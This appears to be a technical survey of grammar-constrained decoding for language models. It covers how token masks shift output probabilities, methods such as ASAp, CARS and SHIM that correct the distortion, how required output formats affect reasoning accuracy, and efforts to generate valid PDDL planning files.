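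The distortion can be no larger than the model's rate of parse errors without a mask. Every valid output keeps at least its original probability p(y) under both masking and discarding, so the two distributions share at least C of their total and can differ by at most 1 − C, which is that error rate. If 2% of a model's unmasked outputs fail to parse, masking can change the probability of any group of plans by at most two percentage points compared with discarding. This assumes a complete mask and the same prompt in both cases. The distortion is therefore mainly a problem for small models, unfamiliar formats and long outputs, where parse errors are more likely. Running the prompt a few dozen times without a mask and counting the parse errors gives a rough estimate of the limit.

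### When masking cannot make the correct answer less likely

In the example, masking raised the probability of the correct plan from 0.09 to 0.1. No permitted output can become less likely under a mask, and Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to prove that, under certain conditions, masking cannot reduce accuracy. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and Y* the correct answer. If the grammar allows Y*, then

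m(Y* | x, R) = p(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ) ≥ p(Y* | x, R)

Masking raises the probability of generating the correct answer if it removes a token the model could have chosen in at least one step of that answer. Otherwise the probability stays the same.

The proof covers a single correct answer, but planning problems often have several correct plans. Masking makes none of them less likely, so their total probability doesn't fall either. If the software always takes the most probable token, and the model would have written a correct and permitted plan without the mask, it writes the same plan with the mask. Each token of that plan was already the most probable one, and the mask doesn't remove it.

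All this assumes a matched comparison, in which the two runs differ only in the mask, but many comparisons also change the prompt. If one run is prompted for JSON and masked, while the other is prompted for an answer in plain English, any difference in accuracy may come from the request for JSON, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

The reasoning must also be the same. This is realistic when the model first reasons in free text and the software applies the mask only to the final answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues cannot predict the effect on accuracy. A constraint that excluded every good line of reasoning would reduce accuracy to zero, and one that allowed only good lines leading to the correct answer would make it perfect. Real constraints remove some good reasoning and some bad, so accuracy can rise or fall.

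Suppose a model explains the task before giving its plan in 90% of its free outputs, and 80% of those plans are correct. In the other 10%, it starts with the plan, and 30% of those plans are correct. A scoring program that finds the plan anywhere in the text gives the model 75%. If a grammar then requires the output to start with a square bracket, the model can no longer explain the task first, and its score drops to 30%.

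This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the scoring accepted outputs that the grammar forbids. Under a stricter program that accepts only a bare list, the unmasked outputs would have scored 3% and the masked outputs 30%. Whether the mask helped or hurt here depends on which unmasked outputs count as correct.

Small differences in format can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that models asked for JSON often put it inside a Markdown code fence (a line of three backticks before and after) or wrote an explanation before it. They counted both as failures because the prompt asked for JSON alone. They argue that anyone who accepts fenced JSON should write a schema that allows the fence. This is consistent, but it makes the unmasked runs look worse than they would in an application that strips the fence with a line of code.

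The last condition is that the grammar must allow the correct answer. A schema that allows at most two actions excludes the three-step dishwasher plan, and a list of permitted objects that omits the dishwasher excludes every plan that works. The probability of a correct answer is then zero, however good the model is. An over-constrained engine can cause the same failure even if the schema is correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the answer field hold any string if the aim is only to enforce a format. But schemas for plans are often meant to restrict the names as well, so the lists of permitted names must be complete.

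### Parse errors that become wrong plans

The theorem covers only correct answers. Masking also makes wrong answers more likely if they fit the grammar, and in the A/B example nearly all the probability of parse errors shifts to these answers. Parse errors fall from 90.1% to 0%, well-formed wrong plans rise from 0.9% to 90%, and accuracy rises from 9% to 10%.

In this example, the mask makes results worse for a program that checks only the format. It raises the share of outputs the program accepts from 10% to 100%, but lowers the share of accepted plans that are correct from 91% to 10%. The parse errors had helped the program reject bad plans, because they came mostly from plans that had started badly. Without the mask, a program that retried after every parse error would need about ten attempts per plan, but 91% of the plans it accepted would be correct.

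If VAL or a simulator also tests every plan, wrong plans are as easy to detect as parse errors. The mask then reduces the average number of attempts needed to get a passing plan from eleven to ten. Turning parse errors into valid but wrong output does the most harm when no such test exists, which is usually the case for a formalizer.

Some of Nguyen and colleagues' results are extreme. In one test, the model must join the last letters of eight names and return the result in a JSON object that also holds its reasoning. Masking raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that parsed from 0% to 100%, but only 1.8% of the masked answers were correct. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share that parsed rose from 0.7% to 96.2%, but no answers were correct with or without the mask.

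Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested grammar-constrained plan generation in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. They gave three small open models four worked examples and then four problems in each of three PDDL domains: stacking blocks, moving crates with trucks and hoists, and scheduling satellite observations. The grammar enforced action names and the number and types of arguments, but not preconditions. For each plan that parsed, they checked whether its first four actions were applicable and led to a state from which the goal was still reachable.

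Every masked plan parsed, but only 1.0% to 2.1% of them passed this test, depending on the model. Without a mask, 38% of the outputs from Qwen2.5-7B parsed, and 4.0% of those passed. That is about 1.5% of all its outputs, compared with 2.0% with the mask. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 2.4% without the mask and 2.1% with it. Masking therefore hardly changed how often an attempt produced a good start. However, it turned about 60% of the outputs from text that a parser would reject into plans that parse but mostly fail the test.

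### Grammar-aligned decoding and its successors

Park and colleagues coined the term grammar-aligned decoding for producing only valid outputs while keeping the model's relative probabilities among them. They also proposed the first method that provably does this, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). It starts as ordinary masking and treats every possible continuation as certain to be valid. After each output, it works backward through the text, adds up the probability of the tokens that the mask blocked, and lowers its estimates of c to match.

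In the A/B example, the first output will probably start with "grab". ASAp then records that only 0.01 of the probability after "grab" is valid. For the next output, "grab" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "open" still has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the probability of "open" rises from 10% to 92%. Once "open" has also come up, the estimate of its valid share drops from 1 to 0.9, and the probabilities of the two outputs are then exact. The estimates start too high and only come down, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to the true values as sampling continues.

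Real grammars have far more than two branches, so this can take a very long time. Park and colleagues used Mistral 7B to draw 2,000 outputs for each of 36 tasks, most of which involved writing small formal programs. On some tasks, the distribution had barely improved by the end.

The effect on correctness was also mixed. On one task, 1,588 of the 2,000 outputs were correct with ASAp and 12 with masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 were correct with ASAp and 363 with masking. Even perfect convergence wouldn't guarantee better answers, because it only restores the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, and these may favor a wrong answer. If the rare valid plan after "grab" had been the correct one, masking would have raised accuracy from 0.9% to 90%, and correcting the distribution would have lowered it to 9%.

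Later methods mostly try to get the same distribution with less work. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) found that ASAp could be further from the target than plain masking after 100 outputs. Rejection sampling was impractical in that test because only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs were valid. Their method starts with a masked output, cuts it off at some point and has the model write a new ending under the mask. It then chooses between the old and new versions based on the probability the model assigns to each, adjusted for how likely masked generation is to produce them. In the version that rewrites the whole output each time, ten rounds would raise the probability of the correct plan in the A/B example from 10% to about 66%. On Park and colleagues' tasks, ten rounds of this version cut the measured distance from the target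 to about a fifth of the distance with masking.

A simpler correction uses numbers already calculated during masking. Loula and colleagues generate several outputs under a mask and weight each by the product of its Zs, which cancels the division by Z at each step. If nine of ten plans start with "grab" and one with "open", the nine have a combined weight of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and the single correct plan has a weight of 0.9. Choosing a plan at random in proportion to these weights picks the correct one 91% of the time. If only two or three plans are generated, there may be none that start with "open", and weighting can't select a plan that wasn't generated. Loula and colleagues therefore also apply the weights to unfinished outputs, in a method called sequential Monte Carlo.

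Parys and colleagues made rejection sampling more efficient with a method called CARS, which samples from the model without a mask and discards invalid outputs. After each attempt, CARS records every token that the grammar would have blocked and removes those branches from later attempts. At the start of the A/B example, an attempt has a 9.9% chance of being valid. After one failure following "grab", CARS removes all the invalid continuations of that word, and the chance rises to 91%. Every output that CARS accepts, including the first, is drawn from the right distribution, whereas ASAp's early outputs are biased.

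Llama 3.1 8B was tested on turning 1,034 questions into database queries. It got 52.5% right with masking and 57.8% with CARS, which averaged 1.11 attempts per question. Plain rejection sampling got 57.6% right with about two attempts per question. Rejection sampling needs only a parser, so it also works through commercial interfaces that don't expose the model's probabilities.

In the planning test, 2.7% to 6.9% of the valid plans from CARS had a good start, about three times the share with masking. These figures are noisy. Parys and colleagues ran four methods that should all produce the same distribution, and for Qwen2.5-7B their results ranged from 4.0% to 6.4%, all well above the 2.0% for masking. Even in the best result, more than nine in ten valid plans went wrong within four actions, so most of the failures came from the models' weakness at planning and not from the mask.

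CARS works poorly when a rule takes effect only late in the output. If the twentieth token has to be a particular word, each failed attempt rules out just one of a huge number of ways to reach that point. In one experiment on writing SQL test files, CARS produced fewer than 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, estimates c with a small statistical model trained before generation. For each grammar, it collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs, records which ones parse, and trains the model to predict c from the parser's current state, the unfinished word and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. On 14 small grammars for formal expressions, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did. The simpler of the two full versions took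 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. With a complete SQL grammar, SHIM took three to four seconds per output, while ASAp took about 84 minutes for one.

The results on database queries were less clear, with masking still closest to the target distribution for one of the four queries. Özgü and colleagues measured only speed and distance from the target distribution, so we don't know whether SHIM's outputs are more often correct. SHIM is worth training when many requests share a grammar, but in planning, a grammar that lists the objects of a single problem changes with every problem, and each new grammar would need another 1,000 outputs and up to five minutes of training.

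## What a required format does to reasoning

By the theorem in the last section, a mask can't make a correct, permitted answer less likely if nothing else changes. But several studies have found that models solve fewer problems when they have to answer in JSON. In many of these studies, the prompt, the scoring or the amount of reasoning allowed changed along with the mask.

### Three comparisons

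A model can answer in free text, in JSON because the prompt asks for it, or in JSON with a mask as well. This allows three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Free text against a JSON prompt without a mask | The prompt effect |
| The same JSON prompt with and without a mask | The mask effect |
| Free text against masked JSON | The combined effect |

A matched comparison measures the mask effect. The combined effect is the sum of the other two effects, provided the scoring stays the same.

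Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured all three. They gave six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. These are the averages over four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX):

| | Correct answers | Output in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | |
| Format prompt, no mask | 57.3% | 55.7% |
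| Format prompt and mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The prompt lowered the score by 4.2 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. A reader who compares only the first and last rows might attribute the whole 5.8-point drop to the mask.

Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the format was wrong. If they had also required the correct format, the unmasked models could have scored at most 55.7%, and the mask would have looked much better.

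Measured accuracy also depends on how the scorer finds the answer. Lee and colleagues first scored the competition maths with a program, which missed correct answers inside the markup. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. Programs can also miss correct answers in free text. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.8% on school maths problems when a program looked for the words "answer is", and 73.7% when a larger model extracted the answers from the same text.

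### The first reports of a loss

In 2024, Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* lists scores for their setting. Llama 3 8B solved 74.7% of the GSM8K school maths problems when it answered in free text and a second model extracted the answer, but 48.9% in constrained JSON. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, its score fell from 70.1% in free text to 28.0% in constrained JSON. Gemma 2 9B lost only about two points on the maths problems. Both Llama and Gemma did better in constrained JSON on a medical diagnosis task, partly because the model that extracted the free-text answers sometimes added words to the diagnosis.

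These are all combined effects. The company dottxt, which makes Outlines, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for free text and JSON were not equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues later found that some prompts also told the model to choose one of "four" options but listed seven, and that the worked examples for one task didn't match its questions. The models tested are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

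*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a required format can make reasoning worse. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. If it may write only a short answer, it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, even when the problem gets larger. Writing intermediate results first lets it use them when producing later tokens, so it can carry out more steps as the text gets longer.

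As Lee and colleagues summarize the proof, a grammar that allows only a finite number of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning limits a model to problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

In planning, the intermediate results are the states between actions. The list "open, grab, put-in" doesn't record that the hand is full after "grab", so the model has to work that out without writing it down. A schema that allows only a list of at most seven actions has a finite number of outputs, so the proof applies to it. But a prompt that forbids explanations sets the same limit if the model obeys it, even without a mask. Adding a free-text field for reasoning removes the limit. The proof also concerns what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't imply that the format hurts performance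 on a three-step plan.

### What the prompt costs

The schemas that Lee and colleagues used had a reasoning field before the answer, but the models still lost accuracy. Most of the loss remained when the researchers added the grammar or worked examples to the prompt. They found a statistically significant change in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they tested, and in 36 of those 39 the change was already present with the prompt alone.

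Shorter reasoning may be one cause. In 71% of cases the formatted output was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and the median change was a drop of 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer. Of the questions models had answered correctly in free text, they got 24.1% wrong with the format prompt alone and 25.9% wrong when the mask was added. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the software sampled tokens randomly and generated only one answer per question.

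Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. When only the prompt required the format, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did 1.2 to 2.5 points better on average than in free text, while the older GPT-5 nano did 5.2 points worse. In masked JSON, the three newer models ranged from 2 points worse to 7.6 points better, depending on the task. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on structured output explains this, because the companies don't publish their training methods.

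GPT-5.4 nano did far worse under masks for formats other than JSON. With an XML mask, its score on competition maths fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Without the mask, the same XML prompts lowered its score by less than 3 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly for masked JSON. If so, good results in JSON are weak evidence of how well a model will perform with a PDDL mask.

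A format can also improve reasoning. On the logic puzzles, where the model has to work out from clues who or what belongs where, format prompts raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 7 to 14 points. Its free-text mistakes were mostly reasoning errors, and the template seems to have made it work through the clues more reliably. In free text, Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model, tended to fill in a table before considering all the clues. The JSON format gave it a field to reason in first, and its score rose.

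### What the mask adds

Nguyen and colleagues changed only the mask. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on maths and letter puzzles, and used an eleventh to extract answers in some runs. They counted an answer as correct only if it was in the format the prompt asked for. The table shows some of their results for joining the last letters of four names. The model reasons inside the JSON in every row except the last, where it reasons in free text first.

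| | No mask | Mask for the format | Mask that also requires four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, free reasoning first | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |

The format mask made no difference for Qwen3-8B, which already followed the format. Qwen3.5-9B could solve most of the puzzles but usually got the format wrong, so the mask raised its score by more than 60 points. The gain would have been much smaller for an application that could read the incorrectly formatted answers.

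Limits on the answer itself helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then gave the answer as "oya". With a mask that didn't allow the answer to end after three letters, the model wrote "oyaa". Some of the other gains came only from reformatting, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene" or 28.00 into 28, which ordinary code could also do.

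For plans, the equivalent is a list of permitted actions and objects. The four-letter rule usually has no equivalent, because nobody knows the right number of steps in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried forcing the output to start with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

### Why another study blames the mask

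Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested six open models on 500 competition maths problems and found that the prompt cost at most 5.2 points, while the mask cost another 9 to 28. They therefore blame the mask for most of the loss. Their main results, however, include a stricter score for a JSON prompt without a mask, which counts only correct answers in valid JSON. The last two columns below put it next to the masked result:

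| | Free text | JSON prompt, any correct answer | JSON prompt, valid JSON only | JSON prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Under the strict score, the mask made almost no difference. Assuming both unmasked tests used nearly the same prompt, the most likely explanation is that the unmasked models solved many of the problems by ignoring the format, which the mask prevented. The same thing happened in the last section's invented example, where a model could no longer explain the task before giving its plan.

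This doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues, who also counted answers in the wrong format, found a mask effect of only 1.6 points. Their models were mostly newer, and their schemas had one open text field for reasoning, while Reddy and colleagues required a list of separate steps. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

Reddy and colleagues explain the loss through the quantity Zₜ from the last section, the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. They measure how far masking moves the model from its normal behaviour by

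D = E[log(1/Z₁) + log(1/Z₂) + … + log(1/Zₙ)]

where E is the average over masked outputs. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of only 0.01, that step alone adds 4.6. If it gives the brace 0.99, the step adds 0.01.

A large D doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. When every valid output has to start with the same brace, dividing by Z₁ raises all their probabilities by the same factor. But the brace's low probability shows that the model would usually have written something else first, often an explanation. Losing that explanation can make the answers worse, and better sampling from the valid outputs wouldn't restore it.

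### Very small models

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, looked at models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 simple questions each, about arithmetic, letters, logic, objects changing hands and calendar entries. Ray compared a JSON prompt with a mask that allowed only a short answer:

| | JSON prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
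| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid JSON | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Most of the lost answers had been in output that a program couldn't use. In arithmetic, the models got 32.2% right without the mask, but only 3.3% were both right and valid. With the mask, 5.3% were both right and valid. Ray is most worried about the last row, because a program that checks only the format would accept all these wrong answers. The effect varied by model, and the mask improved the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B, which had followed the JSON prompt badly.

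In a separate test with 200 calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to produce a JSON call with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Its output was valid every time, with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the model booked a 30-minute meeting with Leo for 180 minutes.

The mask alone is unlikely to have caused this. As the last section showed, masking can shift results by no more than the rate of invalid outputs without it, and none of the 200 requests without the mask produced invalid output. Probably either the prompts differed or the mask blocked some valid output, for instance by requiring a fixed key order or particular spacing.

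All 104 wrong calls had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other mistake, so the errors don't look like a general loss of ability either. Ray didn't trace the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different engine applied the same schema. Anyone using a mask with a small model should therefore compare it with the plain prompt on the same software, and check the content of the calls as well as their format.

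### Reasoning first, formatting later

All the remedies let the model work out its answer before it has to commit to one. The simplest is a reasoning field in the schema:

```
{"reasoning": "Opening the door needs an empty hand, so open comes first.",
 "plan": [{"action": "open", "args": ["dishwasher"]}, ...]}
```

A JSON schema can include a text field for reasoning. The mask allows almost any text in this field, and the model can draw on that text when it writes the plan. The field must come before the plan, so in Anthropic's interface it has to be a required field. In a small test by Ray with four models, adding a reasoning field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%.

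A second remedy is to make two calls. The first asks the question without mentioning a format. The second gives the model its own answer and asks for it in JSON, with or without a mask. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved 42 of their 72 combinations and made 2 worse. This method roughly doubles the number of tokens because the model must read the first answer and write it out again.

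Models trained to reason before they answer can do something similar in one call, if the mask isn't applied to their reasoning. When Lee and colleagues turned this reasoning mode on, the average change from free text to a required format was between −3 and +8 points for each model and task. Compared with a single call without reasoning, the reasoning mode improved 43 of the 72 combinations but made 11 worse, mostly on the logic puzzles.

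The In-Writing method from *Thinking Before Constraining* also needs only one call:

1. The model reasons in free text, with no mask.
2. The software compares each new token with a short list of triggers.
3. When a trigger appears, the software switches on the mask.
4. The model writes the JSON, with its reasoning still in view.

An opening brace is a risky trigger for the mask because models also use braces while they reason, and the mask then cuts their reasoning off. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on the school maths problems when the brace was one of two triggers. It scored 93.4% when the only trigger was the token that normally ends the output, because the mask then waits until the model has finished. Square brackets would be just as risky for plans, since a model may well write a draft plan while it is still reasoning.

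Copying the answer into JSON can still go wrong. In one case the reasoning ended with $52,500 and the JSON contained 52.

The next table compares three of these remedies. The token counts cover only what the models wrote.

| | School maths, Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens | Last letters, Qwen3-8B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked JSON with a reasoning field | 66.9% | 169 | 78.4% | 141 |
| Free text, then a larger model extracts the answer | 73.7% | 186 | 69.4% | 125 |
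| Free text, then a mask at the end token (In-Writing) | 76.2% | 195 | 74.0% | 136 |

In-Writing did best in most of the tests, with the letter puzzle as one exception. It usually added about 5 to 20 tokens to the free text. Extraction added only 2 to 5, but the larger model also had to read its own instructions and everything the first model had written. These additions are small because the final answer is a single number or word. For a plan, both methods would have to write out every action again.

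CRANE, an earlier method, applies the mask only between special quotation marks, so the model can write constrained formulas in the middle of its reasoning. On maths problems with letters in place of numbers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% with CRANE and 30% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In-Writing reached 59%, but the comparison isn't fair, because Nguyen and colleagues checked their own formulas by hand and accepted equivalent ways of dividing and rounding, while the CRANE figures come from the CRANE paper.

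Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free draft. The software adds the draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under a mask. When the draft already contains the answer, the model is much more likely to open with a brace, so the mask removes less probability. If there are several drafts, the software can keep the one whose final output has the highest product of Zs. This selects the draft that was easiest to format, which isn't always the one with the right answer.

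On school maths, drafts raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% with masking alone to 39.0%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. On competition maths, drafts recovered less of the accuracy lost to masking. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 43.6% to 52.8%, still well below the 71.4% it reached in free text, so it seems to have lost many correct answers when converting drafts to JSON. When Reddy and colleagues took a majority vote among 13 drafts before formatting, average accuracy on school maths rose from 78% to 83%, while a vote among 13 masked outputs reached 73%.

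### JSON plans in a grid world

Omelchenko and Strukov (2025), in *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action*, tested masking on actual plans in Minigrid, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds where an agent moves around and handles objects. In the easiest of their three tasks, the agent has to find a key and open a door. In the next, the key is inside a box. In the hardest, the key may or may not be in a box.

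The model received a description of what the agent could see and wrote a plan of one to seven actions. It could choose from "explore", "go to", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle" (which opens things), and from three objects: door, key and box. Ten open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters each wrote plans in three ways:

- without a mask, after an instruction to write only JSON and no reasoning
- with a mask that allowed only the plan
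- with a mask that also allowed an optional reasoning field

The first two come close to a matched comparison. Omelchenko and Strukov also removed any reasoning from the unmasked output and extracted the JSON, so the models didn't lose points just for adding an explanation.

They scored each plan by how much of its beginning matched a reference plan. If the reference has n actions, and σᵢ is 1 when the first i actions all match and 0 otherwise, the score is

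(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) / n

Suppose the reference for the dishwasher is "open, grab, put-in". The plan "open, grab, open" scores 2/3, and "grab, open, put-in" scores 0. A different plan can score 0 even if it works, and extra actions after the end of the reference don't lower the score, even if they undo the result.

Without the mask, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Gemma 3n produced invalid JSON more than half the time. With it, all the plans were valid. Accuracy stayed the same or rose for seven of the ten models on the easiest task, nine on the next and eight on the hardest. Averaged over the three tasks, the relative change in score was:

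| Model | Change with the mask |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +151% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | +70% |
| Gemma 3n | +45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +4.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 1.5B scored zero without the mask, so its relative change is undefined. For a model that started with a low score, a large percentage gain can be a small improvement in score. The strongest models had little room to improve because they were already near the maximum.

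The mask sped up models that reasoned at length despite the instruction not to. Qwen3 4B finished its plans 17 to 25 times faster with the mask, and Qwen3 30B 6 to 8 times faster. Qwen3 30B was just as accurate without its long reasoning, which suggests that these tasks were easy for it. On the hardest task, both DeepSeek-R1 models without the mask reasoned until they reached the 4,096-token limit and never produced a plan. Part of their gain from the mask therefore comes from the token limit, and a higher limit might have reduced it.

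The reasoning field made a clear difference for DeepSeek-R1 8B when the key was in the box. DeepSeek trained this model to produce long chains of reasoning, so it may depend on them more than the other models do. The study is small, with only 31 examples for the easiest task, and it never ran the plans to see whether they worked.

### From puzzles to plans

Arithmetic and letter puzzles end in one short answer, so reasoning and formatting are easy to separate. Once the model has found the answer, it only has to copy it. A formatted plan is long, and each action has to be valid in the state produced by the earlier ones. A formatting step could drop an action, swap two, or replace "dishwasher" with "machine". Studies with one-word answers can't measure how often these errors happen.

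Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to formats that affect only how an answer looks, and exclude constraints that are part of what makes it correct, as in function calls. A plan schema includes both, because its brackets affect only how the plan looks, while its list of permitted actions stops the model from inventing actions.

In one of the test tasks closer to planning, several people swap dance partners or objects, and the model must keep track of the changing state to say who ends up with what. According to *Thinking Before Constraining*, Qwen3-8B scored 84.6% on this task in masked JSON with a reasoning field and 89.2% when it reasoned freely first. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B did better in masked JSON, scoring 61.7% compared with 50.5% after free reasoning. It therefore seems safer to compare both versions on the actual planning task, using a simulator or VAL to check the plans, than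 to assume that free reasoning is always better.

The closest evidence for a formalizer comes from a logic test that Reddy and colleagues used. The model translates a few English sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover works out whether a conclusion follows, much as a solver finds a plan from PDDL. With prompts alone, no model got more than 1% right in the required notation. A mask raised this to between 15% and 23%, and a free draft before the masked output added 1 to 12 points. The format was the main obstacle in this test, so the mask helped far more than it did in maths. The best score was still only 31.5%, and most translations that followed the grammar didn't lead to the right conclusion.

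## Generating PDDL files that parse and describe the right task

A formalizer often writes the rules of the domain as well as the task, so one wrong effect can spoil every plan a solver makes from its files. Researchers have tried grammar masks, better prompts, drafts in other languages and error messages, and these remove different kinds of mistakes.

### From a description to a checked plan

In the usual benchmark pipeline, a solver finds a plan from the model's PDDL, and VAL checks that plan against trusted files. If the solver returns an error, the pipeline can send the error message back to the model for another attempt.

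An early example is LLM+P, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues published in 2023. Its language model writes only the problem file, and a person supplies the domain file.

Kagitha and colleagues (2025) tested eight pipelines for generating both the domain and problem files, using open models under 50 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. The models received the names and parameters of the actions along with the descriptions. The results cover 100 problems each in Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. A pair of files counted as semantically correct if the solver used it to find a plan that VAL accepted against the trusted files. Qwen3-8B produced almost no semantically correct pairs with any technique, so the figures below are for larger models.

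### What a PDDL grammar changed

With a grammar mask in Blocksworld, the output had no syntax errors, but 98% of the file pairs were semantically wrong. Kagitha and colleagues conclude that the mask lowers performance and suggest that the strict grammar may have suppressed tokens the model needed to express the right meaning.

Their comparison can't show this, because the two runs used different models. The masked model was Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason before it answers and which they chose because it worked with the masking software. The unmasked baseline was Qwen3-32B, a newer model that does reason. With the basic prompt, the baseline got only seven of 100 problems right in a single run, and the masked model got two. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

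A matched comparison would have needed Qwen2.5-32B with the same prompt and no mask. The unmasked model might have done no better, since Huang and Zhang found that Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters got nothing right when they wrote PDDL freely. Some of the 98% may also be undeclared names, which the general PDDL grammar accepts.

Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, came closer to a matched test by adding the mask to an otherwise standard pipeline. In Blocksworld, 38% of the plans were correct with the mask and 36% without it. In Logistics, none were correct with the mask. The figures come from a short appendix that doesn't name the model.

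The zero is harder to explain than the 98%. If the unmasked pipeline solves some Logistics problems, as it did in 2025, a complete mask can't remove all those correct answers as long as the model's reasoning stays the same. The grammar may have rejected something the Logistics files need, or the mask may have stopped the model from reasoning first. Kagitha and colleagues report that the model made similar mistakes in all the problems. Every problem in a domain comes with the same domain description, so one mistake repeated in each domain file would be enough to fail them all.

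### Prompts, drafts and second attempts

The other techniques do not restrict what the model can generate. The table gives the main results from both studies, as the share of problems with a correct plan unless otherwise noted.

| Technique | Errors it mainly removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that explains PDDL | Not broken down by type | Blocksworld 7% → 23%, Logistics 57% → 54% |
| Python draft, converted by a library | None, and it adds conversion errors | 16% (QwQ-32B, Blocksworld) |
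| Python draft, rewritten as PDDL by the model | Mostly syntax errors | 68% (QwQ-32B, Blocksworld) |
| Several independent outputs | Mistakes that vary from one output to the next | Up to 2 times the single-output score in Blocksworld, 1.5 times in Logistics |
| Revision from solver and VAL messages | Unbalanced brackets and undefined symbols, then missing parameters and wrong preconditions or effects | Similar gains to several outputs |

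The explanatory prompt introduces the parts of each file and gives an example from an unrelated domain. It helped where the model was weak but made no difference in Logistics, where the model was already fairly good. Asking the model to summarize the task first, or to write the domain file before the problem file, did not improve results in Blocksworld and made them clearly worse in Logistics.

Drafting in Python is meant to help because models have seen far more Python than PDDL. In the 2025 study, the model wrote Python for a library called Py2PDDL, which failed to convert more than half of the drafts into PDDL. In one typical mistake, the code looked up a block by the number 2 when the library had stored it under the name "b2". A strict converter stops at such an error, but a model can infer what the code was meant to do. In 2026, Kagitha and colleagues gave the draft back to the model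 and had it write the PDDL. This gave consistently better results than writing PDDL directly, while a draft in ordinary language gave worse ones.

In the figures for several outputs, a problem counts as solved if any of the outputs is correct, but identifying the correct one requires the trusted files. A user without them can discard the files that don't load or have no solution, but still has to choose among the rest.

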